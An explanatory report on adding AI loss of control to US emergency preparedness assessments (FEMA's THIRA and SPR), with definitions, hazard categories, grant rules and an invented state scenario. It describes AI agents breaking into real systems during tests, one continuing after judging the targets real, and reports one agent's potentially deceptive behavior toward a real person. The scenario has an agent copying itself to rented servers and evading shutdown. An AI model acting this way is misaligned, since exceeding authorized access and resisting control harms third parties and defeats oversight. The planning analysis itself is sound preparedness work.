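# AI loss of control in THIRA and the US core capabilities framework

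## The US preparedness system and the hazard in question

AI loss of control occurs when a general-purpose AI system acts outside human direction and the people responsible cannot readily stop it. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, as the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents can. States, territories and large cities in the United States assess their readiness for emergencies through a standard federal process called the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). A jurisdiction lists the threats and hazards that concern it, estimates how they would affect its people and services, and sets targets for what it should be able to do. Every year it then compares its current capabilities with those targets in a self-assessment called the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs both processes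 and awards grants that depend on them.

### The National Preparedness Goal

The categories for both exercises come from the *National Preparedness Goal*, the federal document on what the country should be able to do in an emergency. The current text is the second edition, from September 2015. FEMA edited it in March 2025 to comply with executive orders and described the changes as minor and administrative. The goal itself is a single sentence that calls for a secure and resilient nation with the capabilities "across the whole community" to prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from its most serious dangers. The whole community means everyone from households and churches to companies and federal agencies.

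Each of the five verbs corresponds to a mission area. Prevention means stopping terrorist attacks only. Protection safeguards people, assets, systems and networks against attack or disaster. Mitigation reduces the harm from future disasters. Response saves lives and meets basic needs after an incident, and Recovery restores housing, infrastructure, the economy and the rest of community life.

The mission areas cover 32 core capabilities, which are functions that governments and their partners should be able to perform. Each has a short definition and some preliminary targets. Mass Care Services, for instance, means giving people water, food, shelter and help in finding their families. One of its targets in the *National Preparedness Goal* is to establish, staff and equip emergency shelters for the affected population. The target gives no number because the affected population could be four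 hundred people in a Vermont valley or half of Houston. A THIRA turns the general function into a capability target, a measurable statement of how much the jurisdiction should be able to do, for how many people or facilities, and how fast.

FEMA publishes the full list of core capabilities, with the mission areas each belongs to. The table below lists each capability once, with the three that span all five mission areas in the first row.

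| Mission area | Core capabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **All five** | **Planning; Public Information and Warning; Operational Coordination** | 3 |
| Prevention | Forensics and Attribution | 1 |
| Prevention and Protection | Intelligence and Information Sharing; Interdiction and Disruption; Screening, Search, and Detection | 3 |
| Protection | Cybersecurity; Supply Chain Integrity and Security; Access Control and Identity Verification; Risk Management for Protection Programs and Activities; Physical Protective Measures | 5 |
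| Mitigation | Community Resilience; Long-term Vulnerability Reduction; Risk and Disaster Resilience Assessment; Threats and Hazards Identification | 4 |
| Response | Situational Assessment; Operational Communications; On-Scene Security, Protection, and Law Enforcement; Critical Transportation; Logistics and Supply Chain Management; Mass Care Services; Public Health, Healthcare, and Emergency Medical Services; Mass Search and Rescue Operations; Fire Management and Suppression; Environmental Response/Health and Safety; Fatality Management Services | 11 |
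| Response and Recovery | Infrastructure Systems | 1 |
| Recovery | Economic Recovery; Health and Social Services; Housing; Natural and Cultural Resources | 4 |

Prevention has 7 core capabilities, Protection 11, Mitigation 7, Response 15 and Recovery 8, counting shared capabilities in every area where they apply. Sixteen of the 32 belong only to Response, Recovery or both, so half of the list covers only what happens after an incident has begun.

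A list of functions reflects all-hazards planning, which means preparing what is useful in any emergency instead of writing a separate plan for each hazard. For example, a shelter works equally well for people fleeing a chemical spill or a flood. If the same is true of AI loss of control, a state only needs to add it to its existing list of hazards.

The way the list was developed gives some reason for doubt. The *National Preparedness Goal* relied on a federal study, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, whose key findings cover natural disasters, pandemics, industrial and transport accidents, terrorism and cyber-attacks, but not AI. For Response and Recovery, the *Goal* also identified the capabilities that a chain of cascading disasters would require, using planning factors from a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. All three cause physical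 damage in a particular place. Much of the Response list (firefighting, search and rescue, the recovery of the dead) suits such events and would be of little use in an emergency that consisted of software running where it should not.

The *National Preparedness Goal* (2015) does consider more than physical destruction. It says that a cyber-attack could cause a power or financial failure, and it calls for planners to build cyber preparedness into every mission area as well as into the cybersecurity capability. It also treats continuity, an organization's ability to keep performing its essential functions during an emergency, as a component of every core capability, which matters for a hazard that could disable an emergency agency's own computers. The document says that the capabilities "are not static" and that officials would refine them as the risks changed. Eleven years later, the list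 in FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2026), the current rulebook for the grants, still has 32 entries.

### Who files, and what hangs on it

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, as amended in 2007, requires the 56 states and territories to report to the federal government each year on their preparedness, according to FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register. They must describe their current capability levels, their target levels, the gap between the two and the cost of closing it. They now report this information through the SPR. FEMA also collects SPRs from urban areas and tribes that take preparedness grants from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department.

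FEMA requires states, territories and high-risk urban areas that receive money from the Homeland Security Grant Program to complete an SPR by December 31 each year and a THIRA every three years. Tribal Nations with a grant from the parallel tribal program must also complete a THIRA every three years and update their SPR each year while the grant is open. These requirements end for a tribe or urban area once it closes out its grant, though FEMA encourages urban areas to continue. For existing recipients, the current cycle began in 2022, so full THIRAs are due in 2025 and 2028.

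FEMA's training page *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* lists three steps for the THIRA: identify the threats and hazards of concern, give them context, and establish capability targets. The workload is not huge by government standards. FEMA estimates that 256 respondents a year spend a total of 88,779 hours on the THIRA and SPR together, or about 347 hours each, which is roughly two months of work for one person. Jurisdictions can charge the cost to the grants.

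All of those respondents are governments. Ordinary counties and small cities do not file under these grants, although FEMA wants local risk assessments to feed into the state's analysis. Companies do not file either, including those that build and run AI systems. The people best placed to know what a particular AI system can do therefore contribute to a THIRA only if a state or city invites them.

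The THIRA and the SPR matter because they are conditions of federal grants. In the *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), the notice that invites applications, FEMA offers $1.064 billion in 56 awards: $394.25 million for the state program, $584.25 million for high-risk urban areas and $85.5 million for joint border security work with local police. FEMA tells recipients to put the money toward national priorities and the capability gaps in their own THIRA and SPR, and to record whether each project builds or sustains a capability. Afterwards FEMA uses the SPR to judge whether the grants worked, for example by counting how many high-priority gaps the recipients have reduced. The same data go into the National Preparedness Report, the federal summary of the country's preparedness.

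A hazard left out of the THIRA can therefore be missed in every later step. If it demands more of some capability than any listed hazard, the target for that capability will be too low and the SPR will show no gap. A project to address the hazard then has a weak case for funding.

Being on the list does not guarantee funding either. The Homeland Security Act requires every project under the state and urban programs to help with preparedness for terrorism. FEMA expressly allows dual-use projects that also serve other hazards, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control without any terrorist involvement does not provide the required link to terrorism. The grant program also leaves Recovery out of its explicit scope, so a state that reports a shortfall in Economic Recovery may find that the grant does not cover it.

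Cybersecurity is the most likely route to grant funding for AI loss-of-control preparedness. It is one of the five national priority areas for 2026, alongside soft targets and crowded places, homeland security task forces and intelligence-sharing centers, election security, and border enforcement. Recipients must spend at least 30 percent of their state and urban funds across these areas. FEMA links cybersecurity projects to 13 of the 32 core capabilities, from Access Control and Identity Verification to Situational Assessment, so a state could strengthen many functions through such projects. FEMA sets no minimum share for cybersecurity, though it requires 3 percent for election security and 10 percent for border enforcement. A separate program, the Emergency Management Performance Grant, supports emergency management agencies in general, and FEMA's summary of its purpose does not mention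 terrorism.

### What counts as AI loss of control

A state needs to know what AI loss of control means before it can enter the hazard in its THIRA, and experts have not agreed on a definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, uses the term for situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review by Bengio and colleagues, defines it differently, as situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts this second definition.

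Both definitions leave out narrow systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays. They differ on what makes an incident serious enough to count. RAND's criterion is the actual or potential consequences of failed oversight, while the Safety Report's is how hard the situation is to reverse. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control on a Friday, scrambles appointments at every hospital in a region, and stops on Monday when engineers find the last machine running it. RAND's definition plausibly covers this, depending on how one reads "potentially catastrophic". The Safety Report's does not, since three days of engineers' work is hardly an extreme effort.

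Gruetzemacher acknowledges that there is no general agreement on the definition and that the other response frameworks he reviews, including RAND's, use broader ones. He prefers the narrow version because it confines the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which he thinks need different treatment and greater urgency. That choice is sensible for someone designing the shutdown of national networks, but it suits a state emergency manager less well, because nobody knows on the first day how hard it will be to regain control. Even Gruetzemacher's own scheme of responses starts with a "Class 0" that includes modest measures such as closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems.

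The broader definition given at the start is more useful for a THIRA: a general-purpose AI system acts outside human direction, and the people responsible cannot readily stop it. Officials can check both conditions during an incident by asking the operator what the system was supposed to be doing and whether the operator can switch it off. However, "readily" is imprecise. It is unclear how to classify incidents that fall between the hospital case, which clearly qualifies, and an agent that deletes the wrong files until its user closes the window a minute later, which clearly does not. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they recommended that governments agree on a shared definition with developers and others. Until that happens, two neighboring states could use the same words in their THIRAs to mean quite different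 events.

The definition does at least separate AI loss of control from misuse and ordinary software failure, which are easy to confuse with it. Suppose a county hospital's computers have stopped working. If a criminal used an AI model to break in and encrypt the patient records, that is misuse, because a person directed the system throughout, and the police have someone to look for. If the records software crashed because its supplier sent out an update with a bug, that is an ordinary software failure. The program has stopped, and the supplier can withdraw the update. But suppose a technology firm had set an AI agent to probe the firm's own network for weaknesses, and the agent carried on into the hospital's network and kept running from other machines after the firm's engineers revoked its access. That is AI loss of control, because nobody asked for the break-in and the people who started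 the agent cannot stop it.

These categories can overlap. Someone might release an AI system on purpose to do damage and then find that they cannot call it back. Misuse would then have become loss of control, and arresting the culprit would not end the incident. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where a system works against the people trying to contain it, from accidental loss of control, where nothing resists them but they cannot keep up with events. His examples of the latter include many AI agents that interact too fast for human oversight, or that compete for resources until they drain an electricity supply or a financial market. Accidental loss of control looks much like ordinary software failure on a large scale, and he recommends a similar remedy, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An adversarial system would call for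 deliberate, escalating measures.

In the first hours, the hospital may be unable to tell which of these it is facing. Whatever the cause, it will need working phones, somewhere to send its patients and someone to find out what is wrong, and the 32 core capabilities are meant to provide functions like these. If the cause is an AI system, someone will also have to stop it, and it is much less clear that any of the capabilities covers that. This report traces what happens when a state assesses AI loss of control, from listing it as a hazard in the THIRA to identifying capability gaps in the SPR.

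## Listing the hazard in a THIRA

Step one of a THIRA produces a list of threats and hazards. FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201*, now in its third edition (2018), gives the instructions, and a state could use them to add AI loss of control to its list without permission. To do this properly, the state has to determine that the hazard meets FEMA's two criteria for inclusion and choose a category for it, and both tasks are awkward for AI loss of control.

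### Sources and criteria

FEMA suggests nine kinds of source for the list: existing emergency plans, earlier risk assessments, forecasts of future risks, hazard mitigation plans, intelligence bulletins, the THIRAs of neighboring jurisdictions, reports on past incidents, laws and policies, and the risk assessments of private companies. Most of these record what someone has already experienced or planned for, which works well for hazards like floods. The useful ones for AI loss of control are forecasts, companies' risk assessments and, since the summer of 2026, incident reports. FEMA also recommends consulting universities, national laboratories, cybersecurity specialists and private firms, so a state has good grounds for inviting an AI developer to take part.

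Neighbors' THIRAs can be hard to get. FEMA's web page *National Risk and Capability Assessment* says THIRA and SPR data are for official use only and cannot be shared outside the federal government, although jurisdictions may share their own. An emergency manager in Oregon who wants to know whether Washington has listed AI would have to ask Washington. The public cannot learn from FEMA how many jurisdictions have listed autonomous AI as a hazard.

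FEMA sets two criteria for listing a hazard in a THIRA. The hazard must be reasonably likely to affect the jurisdiction, and it must make at least one of the 32 core capabilities harder to deliver than any other hazard would. In FEMA's example, a community lists an earthquake, a cyberattack, a flood, an active shooter and a chemical release, and each is the most challenging hazard for at least one capability. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*, a page for the state's emergency managers, restates the rule: "the THIRA is not intended to include less challenging threats and hazards."

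The rule follows from all-hazards planning, since a short list is enough if it contains the worst case for each capability.

Other hazards would strain most core capabilities more than AI loss of control would. It is hard to imagine an AI incident that needs more shelter beds than a major hurricane or more search teams than an earthquake. But a hazard has to be the most demanding for only one capability to be listed, and AI loss of control is most likely to meet that test in capabilities such as Cybersecurity and Operational Coordination, where the main alternative is an ordinary cyberattack. An AI system could be harder to deal with than a criminal gang if it ran on many machines, changed its approach whenever defenders blocked it, and had nobody controlling it who would stop the attack for a ransom.

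Whether it would do these things depends on the scenario, and FEMA leaves the detailed scenario and the impact estimates to step two. A state therefore has to do some of step two before it knows whether the hazard belongs in step one. FEMA requires a jurisdiction to list enough hazards to challenge all 32 capabilities but lets it include as many others as it likes, so a state in doubt can list the hazard. This seems to conflict with the rule that Minnesota repeats, though both come from the same guide.

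A state could instead treat AI loss of control as a variant of the cyberattack it has probably already listed. That would save work, but the scenario would include a criminal with a motive. Planners would provide for a police investigation and perhaps a ransom decision, and they could easily forget to find out who can shut the system down.

### Natural, technological or human-caused

FEMA sorts hazards by cause. Its training page *The Three Types of Threats and Hazards* says that natural hazards come from acts of nature, technological hazards from "accidents or the failures of systems and structures", and human-caused incidents from "the intentional actions of an adversary". An AI system is not an act of nature. Choosing between the other two categories is harder, and the answer depends on how control was lost.

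The first case is an agent that leaves a misconfigured test. Engineers tell it to attack a practice network, but somebody has left a connection to the internet open, and the agent continues into a real hospital's network. The "human-caused" category doesn't fit because there is no adversary. "Technological" fits the cause well. FEMA's *Identifying Technological Hazards*, a page from another course, includes computer database failures and hazards that arise from "certain human activities", which would cover an engineer's mistake.

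The label would mislead a planner. In FEMA's other examples, such as dam failures and train derailments, something breaks and responders deal with the damage. This agent still works, and it is doing the job its operators gave it, but in a place where they did not want it done. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The hospital's technicians would see an intruder on their network, and they would be right to start with the steps they would take against a human intruder.

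Suppose a thief steals a model and runs it as an agent against the same hospital. The thief is an adversary, so the incident is human-caused, like the "cyber incident" that FEMA's *Types of Hazards* lists under that heading. If the agent stops responding to the thief's commands, the misuse has become AI loss of control, and "human-caused" now describes only how the incident began. The developer might be unable to help, since it can't shut down a copy on somebody else's machines.

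An AI agent that pursues its own aim against its instructions does not fit neatly into either the technological or the human-caused category. No human intended the harm, so officials could call it human-caused only by counting the software itself as the adversary. They could call it technological because the developer trained the system to follow instructions and the training failed. That describes the cause fairly, but responders normally assume that a technological hazard, such as a burst dam, will not react to what they do, and an AI agent might.

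The Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which the *National Preparedness Goal* relied on, covered terrorism at length but did not model how terrorists change tactics when defenses change. It therefore gives states no method for estimating what an adaptive AI system might do, whichever label they choose for the hazard.

FEMA applies the same two criteria to every category of hazard, so the label has no formal effect on whether a hazard qualifies. In practice, though, a state that files AI loss of control under "technological" will tend to consult engineers, utilities and the companies that run AI systems. If it files the hazard under "human-caused", it will think first of the police and its fusion center, the office through which state and federal agencies share intelligence. The "human-caused" label also makes it easier to argue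 for the link to terrorism that the main preparedness grants require.

In practice, governments apply these categories more loosely than the definitions suggest. MDReady's *Technological Disasters*, a page from Maryland's public preparedness site, puts cybersecurity under technological hazards, where FEMA would not. Clatsop County in Oregon defines human-caused hazards broadly enough to include error and failed systems. There is also some federal precedent for not naming an actor. Most of the attack descriptions in the 2011 assessment begin with "a hostile non-state actor(s)", but the two cyber entries name no actor, and in 2013 the department changed the title of one from "Cyber Attack against Data" to "Cyber Event affecting Data".

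On balance, "technological" is the better choice. It covers both the misconfigured test and the disobedient agent without inventing an adversary, and a state can handle the stolen model under its existing cyberattack entry while the thief controls it. Planners would then have to state in the hazard description that the system may respond to countermeasures, because readers won't infer this from the label. Choosing it also weakens the case for grants tied to terrorism.

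### Is it likely enough?

FEMA asks jurisdictions to include only hazards that could realistically happen and are likely enough to justify spending money on them. Jurisdictions may estimate a hazard's probability but do not have to. Flood models are good enough to give a figure such as 1 percent a year. For terrorism, FEMA accepts a rough order of magnitude or just "low", "medium" or "high".

Until July 2026, a planner who wanted to list AI loss of control had to rely mainly on forecasts and laboratory results. On July 30, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. It had reviewed its records after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its own models had escaped a test and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our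 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to real break-ins, the earliest in April.

In these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems. By the time it published, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

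The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that they were real. Mythos 5 considered that they might be real, then again concluded that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation, though it was also discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

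The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the same month. In 122 runs of its security tests, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. The institute still called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

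The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical report, which dates the activity to between July 25 and 28. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. It was unsure how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. The institute was not the only outside tester to find such attempts. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had found attempts in July to compromise other people's systems, some of which had succeeded.

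A state can't work out from these counts how often to expect trouble in a year. That would require knowing how many agents are running, what they have access to and how well their operators watch them. The two rates are also far apart. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the British institute's ten in 122 is about one in 12, nearly two thousand times as high. Most of that difference probably reflects the test conditions. Anthropic reviewed runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, but its test environments were supposed to be sealed off, whereas the institute counted runs of tests in which access was open by design.

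The disclosures show that general-purpose AI agents can act against real organizations when nobody has asked them to. This has happened with models from more than one developer and with more than one tester running the tests. At least for minor incidents, this meets FEMA's requirement that a hazard could realistically occur.

There is much less evidence for a catastrophe. The known damage was small, and people could stop the agents once they knew about them, so neither disclosure describes a clear case of AI loss of control. The institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovery, and Anthropic halted its security tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Detection took longer, and Anthropic's earliest incidents were about three months old by then. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally come with a public release, and Anthropic says those safeguards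 would have blocked the behavior. This is reassuring about its commercial products but less so about a stolen copy, because whoever held it would have no reason to install the safeguards.

FEMA does not limit planning to disasters that have already happened. Its table of example hazards includes an attack with an improvised nuclear device, which no terrorist has ever carried out. The Department of Homeland Security also warned in 2011 that an assessment based on historical data may not adequately capture rare but very damaging incidents, especially technological ones. An accurate entry for AI loss of control would describe minor incidents as plausible given the record and the likelihood of a severe one as unknown.

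### Bounded and strict loss of control

The most useful scale of severity for a THIRA comes from the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report by the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The report divides loss of control into three degrees (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). "Deviation" is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

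To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system. Only 12 had an outcome concrete enough for an economic estimate. Four of these ended in human extinction, two involved an engineered pandemic, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and mass manipulation. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

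The lower boundary of bounded loss of control is based on a 2011 Department of Homeland Security assessment, which set minimum consequences for many of the events it considered national in scale. Earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires qualified if they caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyberattack with physical effects qualified if it caused $100 million in losses or one death, and a cyberattack on data qualified if it caused $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted the highest of these figures for inflation to get about $1.4 billion. They classify anything below that as a deviation rather than loss of control.

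They then placed each scenario on a logarithmic scale, using the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

Scores run from 0 for an event that costs $1 to 100 for one that costs $550 trillion. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. Eight scenarios fell between the threshold and extinction, so the Playbook treats bounded loss of control as the literature's main subject.

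The chart has one axis for severity and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. However, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. An AI system that does modest damage but resists removal for six months would need a very different response from one that causes a billion-dollar blackout and stops the same afternoon. The method does not distinguish between these cases, which is a weakness for emergency planning.

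By this scale, the incidents that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute described are deviations. Stix and colleagues classified two earlier cases the same way, a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest price. They concluded in 2025 that no AI event had reached the threshold. They also called some deviations possible "canaries in the coal mine", so a state has reason to record them even if it does not plan around them.

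A state should be careful about adopting the $1.4 billion figure as its own cutoff. Suppose an AI agent disables a regional hospital system for a weekend and one patient dies as a result. The economic loss might be $20 million, which would make the event a deviation in the Playbook's terms. But if analysts treated it as a cyberattack with physical effects, the single death would meet the 2011 threshold for a national-level event. The department deliberately kept deaths and dollars separate, and it set no minimum for some events because public alarm alone could make them national-level events. Stix and colleagues chose one economic figure to make their scenarios comparable, which is reasonable for a literature review but leaves out much of what an emergency manager has to worry about.

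FEMA's own test for a state is whether the event would challenge at least one capability more than other hazards would. An event that cost well below $1.4 billion could pass that test, even though the Playbook would call it a deviation. Strict loss of control would also pass, but listing it would be useless because no capability target makes sense for a state whose inhabitants are all dead. The entry should therefore describe an event that is difficult to contain but not permanent, with the dollar figure used only as a rough guide to national significance.

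### A hazard without a location

FEMA tells each jurisdiction preparing a THIRA to consider only the impacts within its own borders, even if the incident has regional or national effects. The hazard itself can start elsewhere. FEMA's example is a chemical plant accident that harms people downwind or downstream in another community. AI loss of control could fit this description, since the developer might be in California and the servers in Virginia, while the hospital that stops working is in Vermont.

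The comparison is limited because a town can find out which chemical plants are nearby and which way the wind usually blows, but an AI system on the internet is about as close to one town as to any other. Local knowledge, the main thing a state or city contributes to a THIRA, is therefore of little help in judging where an incident will begin.

This is a particular problem for the likelihood criterion. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance of a serious AI incident somewhere in the United States at 10 percent a year. If each incident struck one of the 56 states and territories at random, the risk to any one of them would be about 0.18 percent, or 1 in 560. If an incident struck all of them at once, each would face the full 10 percent. If all 56 assumed a local event, each could reasonably leave the hazard out, even though the country as a whole would face a substantial risk.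 A national entry is one possible remedy.

The timing of AI loss of control is also unclear. The 2011 assessment included only events with "a distinct beginning and end", such as hurricanes and terrorist attacks. Stix and colleagues describe AI loss of control as a possible "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify when people lost control. Anthropic's April incidents are a small example, since for the affected organizations the emergency began when the company contacted them in July.

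FEMA already includes two hazards that can spread across borders. One is epidemics, which it classes as natural hazards. The Department of Homeland Security's pandemic scenario assumed a severe influenza that would make 25 percent of people ill nationwide. A state can apply that rate to its own residents, so a state of six million would plan for 1.5 million patients without guessing where the outbreak started. FEMA still accounts for geography by considering where people live. In one of its examples, a pandemic does the most harm in a community's crowded north because the disease can spread faster there than in the almost empty south.

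For cyberattacks, a state can instead start from its own hospitals, water plants and payment systems, which have physical locations, and ask what would happen if they stopped working. The 2011 thresholds for cyberattacks depend on losses and deaths, regardless of where the attacker is, and FEMA's guide lists attacks on data and attacks on infrastructure as separate hazards.

A state could draw on both the cyberattack and pandemic models to describe AI loss of control. The cyberattack model provides a list of local facilities that might fail, and the pandemic model adds the assumption that neighboring states are in the same position and may have no help to send. The state would still need an equivalent of the 25 percent figure, such as the share of its hospitals that one AI system could disrupt at the same time. The 2011 assessment includes no AI event, so each state would have to estimate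 that share with whatever experts it can find.

Even without that number, a state could write a workable entry in which a general-purpose AI system that started elsewhere disrupts hospitals and utilities in the state and its neighbors, and the operator cannot stop it. This wording leaves the cause open and does not require anyone to know where the system is running. It also follows FEMA's instruction to consider only local impacts. Because of that instruction, no state following the guide would have to plan for stopping the system at its source.

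## Turning a scenario into impacts and targets

Once a state has listed AI loss of control, its officials move to step two of the THIRA, where they write a short scenario, which FEMA calls a context description, and estimate its effects in numbers. In step three, they use these estimates to set capability targets.

FEMA introduced standard wording for impacts and targets in the 2018 edition of its guide, so that jurisdictions would collect "more specific, quantitative information". A standardized impact is a count with a fixed label, such as the number of customers without power. A standardized target is a sentence with blanks for the numbers. *2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*, which applies the three steps to the country as a whole, explains that each target combines an impact, which gives the size of the demand, with a critical task and a time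 limit. For electricity, the task is to restore service to the customers without power, and the jurisdiction chooses how many hours or days to allow.

### An invented state

This example uses an invented state of 6 million people, and all figures for the state are also invented. An AI agent keeps running on rented servers after its developer withdraws its access, and it disrupts two electric utilities and a hospital group. The developer then suspends its commercial AI service, which state offices depend on.

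A context description gives the time, place and conditions that would make an event hard to handle. For its national scenarios, FEMA searched plans and models for the details that would make the impacts worst. In one scenario, a hurricane makes landfall near Galveston on a weekday in mid-September. Local descriptions follow the same pattern. CTCOG (2024), the regional council for central Texas, starts its flood scenario on a Saturday in March, with creeks and lakes already high in a county of more than 470,000 people. Officials there also enter the hazard's category and whether it is terrorism.

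The invented state's entry could read:

> This scenario is in the technological category and does not involve terrorism. It is a Tuesday in late January, and the temperature has been below 15°F all night. Three days ago an AI agent that a developer was using to test its own network copied itself, along with the model it runs on, to servers it had rented from five hosting companies in other states. The developer has withdrawn the agent's access to company systems, but the copies are still running, and the developer does not know how many there are. At 5 a.m. they interfere with the control systems of two electric utilities, and 400,000 customers lose power. By 8 a.m. a hospital group cannot open its patient records, and its 12 hospitals are diverting patients. At noon the developer suspends its commercial AI service because it cannot tell whether the copies are using its customers' accounts.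 Eleven state offices rely on that service, including the one that translates emergency warnings. The copies try another way in when technicians block them.

The scenario depends on the copied model, and an engineer could easily dismiss a version that left it out. Many agents send each request to a model on the developer's computers and would stop as soon as the developer cut them off. To keep running, the agent in this scenario has to carry its own model or find another it can use.

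The sentence about trying another way in supplies the warning that the "technological" label lacks.

### The impact figures

Next, officials would describe the scenario using FEMA's impact categories. Two of the figures are already in the scenario, and officials would have to estimate the rest.

| Standardized impact | Estimate | How the state gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without power service | 400,000 | From the scenario |
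| Affected healthcare facilities and social service organizations | 12 | The hospitals diverting patients |
| People affected | 1,000,000 | 2.5 people per customer without power |
| People affected who have access and functional needs | 130,000 | 13 percent of people affected |
| People affected who have limited English proficiency | 80,000 | 8 percent of people affected |
| People requiring shelter | 20,000 | 2 percent of people affected, because of the cold |
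| People requiring medical care | 600 a day | 50 diverted patients at each of 12 hospitals |
| Jurisdictions affected | 14 | Counties in the two utilities' territory |
| Partner organizations involved in incident management | 40 | 14 county agencies, 17 state and federal bodies, 2 utilities, the hospital group, the developer and 5 hosting companies |
| Hazardous material release sites; miles of road to clear | 0 | Nothing in the scenario causes either |

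"Access and functional needs" is the field's term for disabled people and others who need extra help in an emergency.

Most of this table would look the same if an ice storm had brought down the lines. The state can therefore take its estimates from storm plans and the utilities' outage models, and it doesn't need a theory of AI to work out how many people would lose heat.

The medical figure is the exception because FEMA's standard label calls for a total, and the state has only a daily rate. At 600 patients a day, three days of diversions would mean 1,800 patients and thirty days would mean 18,000. For a storm, the hospital group could estimate the duration from how long its last few outages took to fix. In this scenario, the duration depends on when the copies stop interfering, which the state has no basis for estimating.

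### The targets

FEMA's National Preparedness Assessment Division set out 39 standard targets in the *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix*. For Public Information and Warning, the task is to "deliver reliable and actionable information" to the people affected. For Operational Coordination, it is to establish and maintain "a unified and coordinated operational structure and process". FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2019) use the same wording.

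With the state's numbers filled in and the phrasing slightly shortened, four of its targets would be:

- Public Information and Warning: Within 2 hours' notice of an incident, deliver reliable and actionable information to 1,000,000 people, including 130,000 with access and functional needs and 80,000 with limited English proficiency.
- Operational Coordination: Within 4 hours of a potential or actual incident, establish a unified and coordinated structure across 14 jurisdictions and with 40 partner organizations. Maintain it for 30 days.
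- Infrastructure Systems: Within 72 hours of an incident, restore service to 400,000 customers without power.
- Health and Social Services: Within 5 days of an incident, restore functions at 12 healthcare facilities.

The time limits are goals, and the state chose 72 hours because it decided that people should not go longer than that without heat. Nobody has calculated that the utilities could restore power that quickly with an intruder in their control systems. The yearly review will show how far the state is from meeting the goal. FEMA also found time limits hard to set, and it published its 2019 national targets with them still blank.

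These targets are usable, and an exercise could test all four. If a state tested the warning target with the translation office's AI service switched off, it would find that the 80,000 people with limited English may get their warning late or not at all.

The power target works less well. Suppose the utilities restore power to all 400,000 customers on Thursday and the agent, which still has a working password, cuts off 250,000 of them again on Friday. The state would still have met its target on Thursday. A utility that has repaired a fallen line can normally assume the line will stay up, and FEMA's wording doesn't account for a repair that an intruder keeps undoing. In its own notes, a state could count service as restored only after it has held for, say, 48 hours.

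### The Cybersecurity target

Cybersecurity is one of the capabilities for which AI loss of control is most likely to be the hardest hazard on a state's list, so the scenario should matter most here. FEMA's standard target is that "appropriate authorities review and update cyber incident plans/annexes based on evolving threats" at a chosen interval. The state fills in how many publicly managed or regulated critical infrastructure facilities those plans cover.

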